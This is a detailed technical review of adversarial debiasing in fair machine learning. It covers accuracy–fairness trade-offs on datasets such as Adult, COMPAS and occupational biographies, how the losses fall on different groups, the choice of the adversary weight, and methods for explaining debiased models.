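Elazar and Goldberg's network lost 2.7 points of accuracy even on balanced tweets, where base rates don't force any loss. Some of the loss may come from removing words that help predict both the task label and the protected attribute, and some may arise because one group's tweets are easier to classify than the other's. Adversarial training can also fall well short of the best fair model, because the adversary lags behind the encoder and a large λ can make the adversarial term outweigh the task loss.

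Xian and colleagues' method can separate the accuracy loss that parity requires from any further loss caused by adversarial training. It takes an ordinary model's scores and changes the decisions that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy, until approval rates match across groups. If the scores are accurate probabilities, this gives the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity. An engineer can compare that classifier with an adversarially trained one at the same parity gap. If the adjusted classifier is clearly more accurate, adversarial training has lost more accuracy than parity requires. The comparison slightly favors the adjusted classifier, because it uses each person's group to make decisions.

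On the Adult dataset, at least some of the accuracy loss occurs without adversarial debiasing. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) directly limited the gap between men's and women's average scores in models trained to withstand tampered inputs. For logistic regression, cutting the parity gap from 18.5 points to 9.1 lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, from 74.0% to 69.1%. A small neural network lost 3 points for a similar cut. Neither model received sex as an input, so both had to reduce the gap through features that also predict income.

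### Aligning the groups within each label

One response to the theorem is to hide only some of the information about the attribute. If group 0 repays more often, an accurate h has to contain some information about group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses two adversaries. One is trained to tell the groups apart among people with y = 0, and the other among people with y = 1. The encoder has to make the groups look alike within each label, but h may still differ between the groups to the extent that their labels do.

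They also replace the usual error rate with the balanced error rate, B, which is the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. The encoder and task head minimise

B(ŷ, y) − λ · (B of the adversary for y = 0 + B of the adversary for y = 1)

In practice they use a logarithmic loss, weight each class by the inverse of its size, and connect the adversaries through a gradient reversal layer.

If the groups match perfectly within each label, every head on h satisfies equalized odds. Perfect prediction becomes possible again, because a perfect predictor's parity gap equals the difference in base rates, which lowers its error floor to zero. Zhao and colleagues write as though the floor vanished for every head, which is a slight overstatement. The lender that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters has a gap of 0.18, which leaves a floor of 0.12.

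A lower bound of zero doesn't guarantee small errors, so they also prove that e₀ + e₁ ≤ 2B under equalized odds. For the same lender, B is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the upper limit is 0.8, while the actual sum is 0.4. The groups' error rates differ by exactly |p₀ − p₁| times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. Those two rates are equal for this lender, so it misclassifies 20% of each group.

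COMPAS is a set of records of criminal defendants in Florida, used to predict who will reoffend within two years. On this dataset, the method had the best trade-off of the four fair-representation methods tested, though all four lost accuracy as λ rose. On Adult, the method was the only one that brought men's and women's error rates together, while the others left a difference of about 12 points. But it lost a lot of accuracy in doing so.

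Much of the difference comes from the balanced error rate, which gives the two labels equal weight. In COMPAS, 47% of defendants reoffended, so equal weighting changes little. In Adult, only 25% of people are high earners, so equal weighting lowers the cut-off for predicting a high income from a 50% chance to about 25%. Someone with a 30% chance is then predicted to be a high earner, and that prediction is wrong 70% of the time.

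### Equalized odds can cost accuracy too

Equalized odds permits a perfect predictor, but enforcing it can still reduce accuracy. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes that demographic parity tends to reduce accuracy, while equalized odds often reduces it little or not at all. Zhong and Tandon (2024) are less optimistic in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*. They derive an upper limit on the accuracy of any classifier for a given departure from equalized odds and compare it with existing methods on COMPAS, Adult and law school records. They find that differences between the groups can rule out a model that is both accurate and nearly fair.

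*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* by Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) illustrates the reason with a college that admits people on an exam score. Half of each group is qualified. Qualified people score 4 on average in both groups, while unqualified people average 1 in the disadvantaged group and 0 in the other. The standard deviation is 1 in every case. The most accurate cut-offs lie halfway between the averages, at 2.5 for the disadvantaged group and 2.0 for the other. With these cut-offs, the college misjudges 6.7% of the disadvantaged group and 2.3% of the other, so it is more likely to turn away qualified people in the disadvantaged group.

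The college could achieve equality of opportunity by lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2.0, but it would then admit 16% of that group's unqualified applicants, and the group's error rate would rise to 9.1%. Raising the other group's cut-off to 2.5 would also work, but that group's error rate would rise to 3.7%. Equalized odds would require the other group's error rate to rise further, from 2.3% to at least 6.7%, because no rule based on the score can get the disadvantaged group's error rate below 6.7%. The theorem's lower bound is zero in all these cases because the base rates are equal.

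*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that if nothing can improve predictions for the worse-off group, the only way to equalise errors is to make predictions worse for everyone else. It adds that researchers have often improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data. Dutta and colleagues prove that new information helps only if it reveals something about the label that the existing features do not. In their example, a second test on which qualified people average 2 and unqualified people average 1 would cut the disadvantaged group's error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%.

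At the other extreme, *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some data with uncertain outcomes, no predictor can satisfy equality of opportunity and be more accurate than the best constant answer. The invented town is such a case. Within a group, nothing in the data separates repayers from defaulters, so any rule approves both at the same rate. A lender that approves repayers at the same rate across groups must therefore approve everyone at the same rate, which returns its accuracy to 55%.

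### When the labels are wrong

All these losses are measured against the recorded labels. Suppose that 60% of both groups really repaid, but the lender's staff wrongly recorded half of group 1's repayers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are 60% and 30%, as before. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would satisfy parity, but it would disagree with the records for 30% of group 1. Its error rates for the two groups would sum to 0.30, exactly the theorem's minimum. A model that reproduced the records would score 100%, but in group 1 it would refuse 30 good borrowers for every 100 applicants.

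In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan object that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then score those models against the same labels. Since nobody has the correct labels for real data, they simulated the bias. In one experiment, they treated the COMPAS labels as correct, sampled the records so that both groups had the same base rate, and then corrupted the labels to disadvantage one group. The fairer classifiers did worse than an ordinary one on the corrupted labels but better on the correct ones, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

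The result depends on the groups really having equal base rates. When Wick and colleagues left the original difference in place, enforcing parity reduced accuracy, even when measured against the correct labels, until the simulated bias became large enough to outweigh that difference. None of their fair classifiers used an adversary.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that training for equality of opportunity can recover the best classifier from labels biased in this way, and reports that equalized odds behaves very differently. In the town with faulty records, a correct model approves every recorded repayer in both groups, so it satisfies equality of opportunity. But it also approves 30 of the 70 people in group 1 whom the staff recorded as defaulters, because those 30 really repaid. Its measured false positive rate is therefore 43% in group 1 and zero in group 0, so training for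 equalized odds would penalise it. Conditional alignment has the same weakness, because one of its adversaries trains on the recorded defaulters.

Label errors of this kind harm fairness more than a shortage of data does. When *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* flipped growing shares of a disadvantaged group's positive labels, fairness suffered considerably more than when it reduced the number of examples from the group. The harm was mostly to that group's true positive rate.

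A more sweeping version of the argument is that accuracy should count only when measured on ideal data. Dutta and colleagues, who assume that the labels are correct and the features biased, prove that any fair classifier with reduced accuracy would be the most accurate one on some ideal set of data. But they construct that set to fit the classifier. In the exam example, it describes a world in which unqualified people in the disadvantaged group average 0 instead of 1, and the proof doesn't show that this is the true world. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes a more demanding approach, using a causal model to adjust the data towards a fairer hypothetical world. Anyone who disputes the result can at least examine the model's assumptions.

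Adversarial debiasing itself has done less well when scored against correct labels. Parikh and colleagues took accurate outlines of faces and shrank half of the women's outlines in the training data. An ordinary network reached 93.1% overlap with the accurate outlines, with a gap of 5.5 points between men and women. With a gradient reversal layer, overlap fell to 92.4% and the gap grew to 6.7 points. On images of skin lesions, the layer narrowed the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 points to 13.9, but average overlap fell by 1.4 points. Parity helped in Wick and colleagues' simulation because it directly opposed the label error, raising a positive rate that the corrupted labels had lowered, whereas hiding a person's sex from h gives the network no information about where the edge of a face should be.

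Biased labels can also make a model look fairer than it is. When Parikh and colleagues raised the share of shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the faulty outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

The biased-label argument therefore needs evidence about the labels. It is strong when the label records someone's judgement, such as a past hiring decision, or is an incomplete record of behaviour, such as an arrest, but it is weak for the Adult dataset, where the label is a person's income. Unfair pay may well explain why fewer women earned over $50,000, but a model that predicts more of them did is still wrong about what they earned.

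## How much accuracy is lost in practice, and who bears the loss?

Adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% in a 2018 experiment on predicting income. Zhang and colleagues called this a small effect. They had trained a logistic regression on the Adult census data twice, once alone and once against an adversary for equalized odds, and tested both versions on the same 16,281 people. Most of the extra mistakes concerned women, according to the counts they published for each sex.

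### Who paid in the income experiment

| | Women, ordinary model | Women, debiased model | Men, ordinary model | Men, debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners found | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High earners missed | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Low earners labelled high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Low earners labelled low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

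The paper doesn't give the accuracies in the last row. They are calculated from its counts, as are the other comparisons between women and men below. The debiased model made 249 more mistakes than the ordinary one. Of these, 191 (77%) were about women, who made up only a third of the sample.

After debiasing, predictions were still more accurate for women than for men, but labelling every woman a low earner would have been nearly as accurate, since 89.1% of the women were low earners. The ordinary model beat that figure by 3.8 points and the debiased model by only 0.3. Labelling every man a low earner would be right 70.0% of the time, and both models beat that by about 12 points.

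The kinds of mistake also differed by sex. The debiased model wrongly labelled 193 more women as high earners and correctly identified 2 more who were. It wrongly labelled 164 fewer men as high earners but missed 222 more who were.

Adversarial training made both error rates nearly equal for women and men, mostly by raising the rate for the group that had the lower one. Compared with the ordinary model, the false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The rise for women accounts for about two thirds of the narrowing. The false negative rate went from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and from 36.7% to 43.5% for men, so almost all of that narrowing came from missing more high-earning men.

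Debiasing made the model worse at telling high-earning women from other women. The debiased model labelled 195 more women as high earners than the ordinary model did, but it correctly identified only 2 more high-earning women. About 5% of the women the ordinary model labelled "low" were really high earners, so switching 195 of them at random to "high" would have found about 10. A lower cut-off for women therefore can't explain the result. The likely reason is that debiasing changed the weights on inputs such as marital status, which are related to both sex and income.

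Zhang and colleagues trained each version once, so some of this may be luck. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary network on the Adult data ten times, with a new split each time. The standard deviation was 0.34 points for accuracy and 2.9 points for the gap between the sexes in true positive rates. The 1.5-point loss of accuracy is probably real, but the nearly equal rates at which the debiasedV network missed high-earning men and women could be partly chance. Zhang and colleagues report that the remaining gap of 1.1 points is not statistically significant. With only 590 high-earning women in the test data, a true gap of 5 points would also be compatible with their result.

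### When a false positive harms and when it helps

Whether the 193 women lost anything depends on how the prediction is used. If a lender approves people the model labels as high earners, these women get loans that the ordinary model would have denied them. Altogether, 195 more women and 386 fewer men would get loans, so men would have the stronger complaint. The women's gain might not last, since a person who can't afford a loan may be worse off for getting it.

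If a welfare office uses the same prediction to decide who is too well off for support, the effects on women and men reverse. The 193 women lose support they are entitled to, and 164 fewer men do. These counts are the same in both cases, and accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it can't show which group is worse off.

The lender has a further problem. Of the women whom the ordinary model labelled as high earners, 73% were, compared with 75% of the men. After debiasing, the figures were 51% and 78%. Most of this difference follows from equalized odds itself. If t is the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and p the base rate, the share of positive predictions that are correct is

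t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

With t = 0.56 and f = 0.07 for everyone, this gives 50% for a group in which 11% are high earners and 77% for a group in which 30% are. Zhao and Gordon cite Chouldechova's theorem that when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot equalise both error rates and this share as well. A loan officer who sees only the approved files would find the model wrong for half of the women and fewer than a quarter of the men. The officer might well start to distrust approvals for women, which would undo some of the method's intended benefit.

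### The objection to levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to this way of reaching equality. They borrow the term "levelling down" from philosophy and use it to mean making predictions worse for a better-off group without improving them for anyone else. They think the field does this unintentionally because it measures only the gaps between groups, not how well each group fares. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default".

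Their simplest argument comes from medicine, where accurate predictions are valuable in themselves. If a screening program finds fewer cancers in one group to match another, some patients die and nobody benefits. They also argue that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, can stigmatise them, and falls short of the aims of equality law. Few theories of justice support it. A theory that prioritises the worst off, for instance, gives no reason to favour a change that does not help them.

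In the income experiment, the debiased model missed 222 more high-earning men and found 2 more high-earning women, so the change in false negatives was almost entirely added errors for men. The pattern is less clear for false positives, because men started with the higher rate and theirs fell.

In adversarial training, only the task loss discourages levelling down. An adversary for equalized odds does worse whenever the two groups' predictions become more alike, whichever group's predictions have changed. Making predictions worse for one group is also easier than improving them for the other. A network can miss more high-earning men without learning anything, but to find more high-earning women it needs better information or has to mislabel more low-earning women.

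The objection is weaker when what is being distributed is scarce. A lender with a fixed budget can give more loans to one group only by giving fewer to the other, and Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition excludes losses that are linked to another group's gain in this way. Predictions are not scarce in the same sense, because a correct diagnosis for one person doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another.

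As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", which sets a minimum rate that every group must reach. In the income experiment, the rule might require the model to find at least 63% of high earners of either sex, the rate that men already had. The model would then have to find 49 more high-earning women and could leave its predictions for men unchanged. It would probably also mislabel more low-earning women, but the high-earning women it newly found would benefit.

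In Yesmin and Akter's model of flood damage in Bangladesh, debiasing lowered the average error from $3.50 million to $2.89 million in the wetland region and raised it from $2.12 million to $2.89 million elsewhere. They describe the increase as intentional redistribution, but they don't show that the improvement in the wetland region required it. The figures are also hard to trust. A little over half of the places are in the wetland region, so the ordinary model's overall average error should be about $2.9 million, but they report $2.64 million.

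### How the loss grows with λ

The income experiment gives one result for one schedule of λ. Zhao and Gordon ran the same network at four fixed values of λ, which shows how much accuracy is lost with each increase. Their network had three hidden layers of 500, 200 and 100 units, and the adversary took the last layer as input and had a 50-unit hidden layer. They also used the Adult data, with demographic parity as the aim. They report the sum of men's and women's error rates and the difference between them, from which each rate can be calculated.

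| λ | Error, everyone | Error, men | Error, women | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 8.1% | 0.190 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 0.028 |

Raising λ to 5 lowered the network's accuracy by 0.9 points and closed more than four fifths of the parity gap. Raising it further to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but reduced the gap by only 0.004. This last step lost more than a hundred times as much accuracy for each point of gap closed as the earlier steps combined.

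Women again lost more accuracy than men at the moderate setting, λ = 5. Their error rate was about 1.5 points higher than with no adversary, compared with about 0.6 points higher for men. At λ = 50, the increase was more than 4 points for both groups, and the network had lost about half of its advantage over simply labelling everyone a low earner, which would be wrong 24.6% of the time.

The table has no measure of spread, so the smallest differences in it mean little. The 0.2-point rise in error at λ = 0.1 is well within the variation between training runs in FFB.

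When Yesmin and Akter set λ to 1, the largest difference between districts in predicted damage fell by $2.72 million, and the share of the variation in damage that their model explained fell from 81.1% to 78.4%. Doubling λ lowered the explained share by nearly as much again, to 76.1%, but reduced the difference by only another $0.28 million. The test set is too small for these results to prove anything alone, but they agree with the census runs.

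### Cases with little loss, or a gain

Rohanian and colleagues report one of the smallest losses. Training with three adversaries and λ = 2 lowered the accuracy of their COVID-19 model from 82.2% to 82.0%. Their other main measure, AUC, fell from 0.862 to 0.855. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one. It also fell slightly on patients from other hospitals, from 0.864 to 0.859 in Birmingham and from 0.861 to 0.851 in Bedford.

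Yet it isn't clear how much information about the protected attribute was removed from this model. To test for leakage, Rohanian and colleagues trained attackers on the ordinary model's representation and applied them unchanged to the debiased model's. Two networks that start from different random weights usually arrange the same information differently, so an attacker trained on one will tend to fail on the other even if nothing has been removed. An attacker trained on the debiased model's own representation might have recovered much more. The loss of accuracy may be small partly because little information was removed.

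To check whether debiasing hurt particular groups, they also trained on one group, such as women or white patients, and tested on everyone else. AUC changed by less than 0.002 in all six tests. This suggests that the model transfers well between groups, but it doesn't show who bears the loss when one model serves everybody.

Adversarial training can even raise accuracy. When Han and colleagues trained a network on tweets with a single adversary, it predicted sentiment with 74.3% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary network. Their training data linked dialect to sentiment, with the same 80% skew as Elazar and Goldberg's unbalanced tweets, but their test data were balanced. The ordinary network had learned to use dialect to predict sentiment, which didn't help on the test data, so an adversary that discourages this should improve accuracy. If the test data had been skewed like the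 training data, dialect would have been a useful clue, and the adversary could easily have lowered accuracy.

These experiments also show that raising λ reduces bias only up to a point. As Han and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to about 1, accuracy rose for both groups of writers and the gaps between them shrank. When λ exceeded about 16, the model became more biased again.

### The loss of 45 points

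The largest reported loss comes from a different task, predicting which of 28 occupations a person has from a short online biography, with gender as the protected attribute. In He and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary network was right 81.3% of the time and an adversarially debiased one 36.1%. Majumder and colleagues report almost the same fall, from 81.1% to 36.7%.

The second result adds little to the first. The papers share their authors and their type of network, and the scores for the other models included in both are nearly identical. Majumder and colleagues used a sample of 500 biographies, so they were very probably scoring the same kind of baseline on fewer cases, not repeating the experiment independently.

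An accuracy of 36% is close to useless here. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists 76,748 professors among the roughly 257,000 people in the training data, so a program that always answered "professor" would be right about 30% of the time. The debiased network kept only about an eighth of the ordinary network's advantage over that program.

Differences between men's and women's occupations force a much smaller loss than this. Extended to 28 occupations, the base-rate floor on the sum of the two groups' error rates is about 0.23, while an accuracy of 36% implies a sum of about 1.3. Comparing adversarial debiasing with a simple alternative is a better test.

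He and colleagues measured unfairness by the gap between men and women in true positive rates, combined over all the occupations (a root mean square). The ordinary network had a gap of 0.184 and the adversarial one 0.057. Now take a program that rolls dice for each biography. With probability 0.31 it gives the ordinary network's answer, and otherwise it says "professor". The second answer treats men and women identically, so the gap shrinks to 0.31 × 0.184 = 0.057, exactly the adversarial network's figure. The accuracy is

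0.31 × 81.3% + 0.69 × 29.8% ≈ 46%

This absurd program is as fair as the adversarial baseline by that measure and about 10 points more accurate. The debiased income model passes the same test easily. Mixing the ordinary income model with the answer "low earner" until its gaps were as small as the debiased model's would reduce its accuracy to about 77%, compared with the 84.5% that Zhang and colleagues obtained.

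Poor tuning is the most likely explanation for the biography result. He and colleagues report the settings of their own method, and how its results change with them, but no value of λ for the adversarial baseline and no search for one. A search would probably have rejected this model. In the 2022 evaluation, Han and colleagues choose settings by the distance to a perfect model:

distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + gap²)

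Lower is better on this measure, and the ordinary biography network scores 0.26 while the adversarial one scores 0.64. Anyone who tuned λ this way and included λ = 0 would have preferred no debiasing to the model in the table.

There are also signs that the network had collapsed. He and colleagues checked for remaining gender information with a classifier trained beforehand. Its F1 score fell from 0.98 to 0.36, below the roughly 0.5 expected by chance. If the score is an average over the two genders, the classifier would get 0.35 by labelling everyone male, which could happen if the debiased network's output contained none of the patterns the classifier had learned.

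The same paper's other adversarial baseline, which detects toxic comments, may also have failed. Its F1 score for toxicity fell from 0.73 to 0.46. He and colleagues' own method also scored 0.46, at three settings, when it could use only 30% of the words. One possible explanation is that the models called every comment harmless, which would give an averaged F1 of 0.46 if about 86% of the comments were harmless.

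Other methods kept far more accuracy on the biographies. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which deletes revealing directions from h, had 75.2% accuracy and a gap of 0.095 in the results listed by He and colleagues. Majumder and colleagues say the adversarial model's accuracy is low because it can't explain itself or take feedback from users. That can't be right, because the ordinary network and INLP don't explain themselves either.

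### What the larger comparisons found

Adversarial training did well on the biographies when Han and colleagues tuned it. They compared eight debiasing methods, including one with a single adversary and one with several diverse adversaries, using a fixed pretrained language model with two trainable layers on top. They varied the mix of occupations and genders in the training data but kept the test data the same. When they varied only the gender balance within occupations, all the methods reached similar accuracy except one that discards training data. They judged the two adversarial methods the best on this dataset. They attribute this to the adversaries not using the label, so that having 28 occupations instead of 2 doesn't affect them.

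Ignoring the label was a weakness in classifying tweets by sentiment, where the aim was equal true positive rates. Giving more weight to rare combinations of dialect and sentiment worked better, as did penalizing differences in loss between groups. Unlike the adversarial methods, both kept their accuracy when happy tweets greatly outnumbered sad ones.

Debiasing improved predictions on a third task, rating how positive a Facebook post is on a scale from 1 to 9. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.63 for the ordinary model to 0.69 with one adversary and 0.70 with INLP. Fairness between men and women, scored out of 100, rose only from 85.2 to 85.8 with the adversary, but reached 88.5 with INLP. The dataset is small, and Han and colleagues suspect that the more complex methods overfitted it. The adversary may have improved accuracy by limiting what the network could memorise, rather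 than by removing information about gender.

They conclude that no method is best everywhere and that much of the ranking depends on the make-up of the data. There is therefore no standard figure in the literature for how much accuracy is lost to adversarial debiasing.

For the broader FFB benchmark, Han, Chi and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets of census, credit, court and image data, preparing the data the same way for every method. They used gradient reversal for the adversarial methods because it trains more stably. The best trade-off between accuracy and fairness came from a method that has no adversary and instead penalises HSIC, a direct measure of statistical dependence. They also found that engineers can generally control the trade-off by adjusting the weight on fairness, though adversarial debiasing appears to be the exception. That exception fits the erratic effects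 of λ in the experiments on tweets.

The benchmark is useful partly because it shows how unreliable earlier comparisons were. Across five earlier papers, the accuracy reported on Adult differed by up to 17 points. Some of that spread must come from the methods themselves, but differences in how the data were cleaned and split also contribute, and the effect people want to measure is often only a point or two.

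Some popular datasets are also poor tests of fairness. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, an ordinary network had a parity gap between the sexes of 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. A method could therefore appear to halve the gap by luck. Han, Chi and colleagues advise against using this dataset for such tests.

### Comparing curves instead of single results

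A paper that reports one accuracy and one parity gap for a method shows the result of only one setting. On Adult, Zhao and Gordon's run at λ = 50 lost 4.4 points of accuracy, while their run at λ = 5 lost 0.9 points and reached almost the same parity gap. If they had published only the λ = 50 run, readers would have concluded that near-parity on Adult requires giving up 4.4 points. Someone promoting a rival method could still cite only that figure without writing anything false.

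Differences in the cut-off for a positive prediction can also make results hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues compared their error rates with those from Beutel and colleagues' earlier experiment on the same census data. But even the two models without debiasing had very different false negative rates for women, 44.9% in one and 6.5% in the other. The earlier experiment must have used a very different cut-off or counted the other label as positive, so comparing the debiased models gives only weak evidence about which adversary is better.

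The remedy is to train each method several times at each of many values of λ and plot accuracy against the gap. A run can be dropped if another run is more accurate and has a smaller gap. In the census table, this rules out λ = 0.1, because training without an adversary gave higher accuracy and a slightly smaller gap. The remaining points form the method's curve. Two methods can then be compared at the same gap, and if their curves cross, the better choice depends on how large a gap the user will accept.

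Two easily computed reference points belong on the same plot: the ordinary model and the best constant answer. Choosing randomly between their answers, with varying probability, can reach any point on the straight line between them, so a debiasing method that falls below the line does worse than this random mixing. Plotting the line would have immediately exposed the problem with the biography baseline.

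Choosing the final model from the curve still requires a value judgement about how much accuracy to trade for fairness. The distance measure in the 2022 evaluation treats a point of accuracy and a point of fairness as interchangeable when both are equally far from perfect. That may suit a researcher ranking methods, but a hospital or a bank has no particular reason to adopt it. Whoever chooses the model should use validation data and report the result on separate test data, because the best of fifty runs will look better on the data used to select it than it really is.

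Plotting overall accuracy on the vertical axis also hides who bears the loss. In the income experiment, accuracy fell by 1.5 points overall, but by 3.5 points for women and 0.5 for men. Separate curves for women and men, with false positives and false negatives plotted separately, would have shown this difference. They would also show whether another value of λ could have narrowed the gaps without removing nearly all of the model's ability to predict women's incomes.

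## Why does an adversarially debiased model give no reasons for its decisions?

Critics of adversarial debiasing often complain that it produces a black box, a model that gives no reasons for its answers. Majumder and colleagues call their adversarial baseline "incapable of producing any rationales". A rationale is the part of an input, such as a few words, that is enough to produce the prediction. He and colleagues describe methods of this kind as working "in a black-box style", which makes it hard for people to understand or trust the debiasing. Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, object that the representation h is a vector that means nothing to a reader, unlike the job applicant's photograph or list of qualifications it replaces. They think the public needs to see how a system achieves fairness in order to debate it.

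These objections are partly right. The model outputs a label without a reason, but so does almost any other classifier. It is largely true that nobody can see what training removed, or how much, but people can still explain the model's decisions.

### A label without a reason

In Majumder and colleagues' results, the explanation scores are blank for both the adversarial model and the ordinary network, which has no adversary. Neither model has a component that picks out words. The models with scores have an extractor, which selects part of the text and passes only that part to the classifier. An engineer can combine an extractor with an adversary.

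Paul and colleagues did something close to this in their model that predicts the age of mice. They added a filter that multiplies each gene's activity by 0 or 1 before it reaches the encoder. Training adjusts the chance of keeping each gene, and a threshold on that chance then determines which genes are kept. The filtered model predicted age about as well as the unfiltered one. Many of the genes it kept in every round of validation are involved in known ageing processes, such as the disposal of damaged proteins. The list of kept genes shows which inputs an adversarially trained model relies on, but it is the same for every mouse, so it doesn't explain any one mouse's prediction.

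Some adversarially debiased models need no added component to explain their decisions. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues predicted income with logistic regression, a model whose weights anyone can read.

### What training removed, and how much

The complaint that the removal is hidden is stronger. The adversary weight λ sets how strongly training discourages the model from encoding the attribute, but nothing specifies how much of the attribute should be removed. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, leakage sometimes rose with λ, so an engineer who chooses λ doesn't know in advance how much of the attribute will remain.

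An attacker can measure how much of the attribute remains, but not which useful information disappeared with it. An example from He et al. is a sentence about a congressman who is good at singing. A model that loses the word "congressman" because it reveals his gender might label him a singer. If the loss happens inside h, the wrong label may be the only sign of it. A decoder can make some of the change visible, as it did when Edwards and Storkey's network removed the text from photographs, but most adversarial models have no decoder.

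A model's error rates can be compared across groups without seeing inside the model, so He and colleagues go too far when they write that these methods provide no evidence of bias mitigation. They themselves report a much smaller gap in true positive rates between men and women, which is such evidence.

### Explaining a single decision

Several techniques explain a model after training. Zhang and colleagues' toy model is small enough to show how they work. It has two inputs, the protected attribute r (0 or 1) and a measurement u, and after training for demographic parity it predicts

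ŷ = σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

Suppose a lender uses this model and approves anyone whose predicted probability is above 50%, which means log-odds above zero. A person in group 1 with u = −0.2 has log-odds of −0.12, so the lender refuses the loan.

A saliency map shows how quickly the output changes with each input. It uses gradients with respect to the inputs rather than the weights, as in training. Here, the gradients of the log-odds are 0.6 for u and −0.6 for r.

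Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the difference between this person's score and the average score among the inputs. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages the result over every possible order. For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average score when only the inputs in S have this person's values. In a model that simply adds up its inputs, the order makes no difference. Each share is then the input's weight times its distance from the average. Both inputs average 0.5 in the toy data, and the average log-odds are 0.6. So u contributes 0.6 × (−0.2 − 0.5) = −0.42 and r contributes −0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.30. Adding both to 0.6 gives −0.12, the person's actual score.

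A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. This person would have got the loan with any u above zero. They would also have got it if they had been in group 0 with the same u, because the log-odds would then have been 0.48.

All of these techniques also work on a deep network trained with an adversary. Saliency maps need gradients, which any network trained this way has, and the other two only require running the model on altered inputs. All three trace a decision back to x, so they work even though a reader can't interpret the numbers in h. Quadrianto and colleagues' objection therefore applies less to a lender explaining its own decisions than to a company that sells h to others.

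### A study that did explain such a model

In *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020), Begley, Schwedes and colleagues applied Shapley values to a network debiased with the 2018 method. They first trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 50 units on the Adult data and froze it. They then trained a second network of the same size against an adversary and added its output to the first network's log-odds as a correction. This let them explain the original model, the correction and the corrected model separately.

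They also designed Shapley values that explain unfairness instead of a single score. They replaced the model's output f(x) with

f(x) · (−1)ᵃ / p(a)

where p(a) is the share of people in that person's group. Averaged over everyone, this quantity equals the average score of group 0 minus the average score of group 1. The Shapley values therefore divide that gap among the inputs.

In the original model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input and also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. The correction reduced the predictive value of sex, marital status and "relationship", a column with entries such as husband and wife. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other inputs. Like the toy model, the network used sex to cancel the information about sex in the other inputs.

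Training the correction separately barely reduced accuracy on Adult when the parity gap was limited to 0.02. The corrected model was 83.1% accurate, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained model built from scratch. When Begley and colleagues limited the equalized odds gap to 0.01, the model built from scratch gave everyone the same answer and was 75.4% accurate, while the corrected one reached 83.5%. On the COMPAS records, the corrected model was about one percentage point less accurate for most levels of parity, or roughly ten extra mistakes in a test set of about 1,050 people.

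A more recent example offers weaker evidence. In *Enhancing Fairness and Explainability in Student Performance Prediction Using Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Hou and Chen (2026) combined adversarial debiasing with SHAP, a tool for computing Shapley values. They name study time, parental education and previous grades as the strongest influences on predicted results in Portuguese schools. However, two of their three models, random forests and XGBoost, consist of decision trees, and an adversary cannot send a gradient through those.

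### How an explanation can mislead about fairness

A correct explanation can still mislead people about whether a model is fair. Comparing the toy model with the ordinary model it replaced, σ(0.7u + 0.7r), shows this. The table gives Shapley values in log-odds, calculated from the two formulas.

| | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of r's contribution | 0.35 | 0.30 |
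| r's share of all contributions, by size | 29% | 29% |
| Group 1's average lead due to u | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Group 1's average lead due to r | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Group 1's total lead | +1.4 | 0 |

Many software tools rank inputs by importance. Such a ranking would show that both models rely on the protected attribute to the same extent, even though only the debiased model satisfies demographic parity. The difference appears only in the sign of r's contribution.

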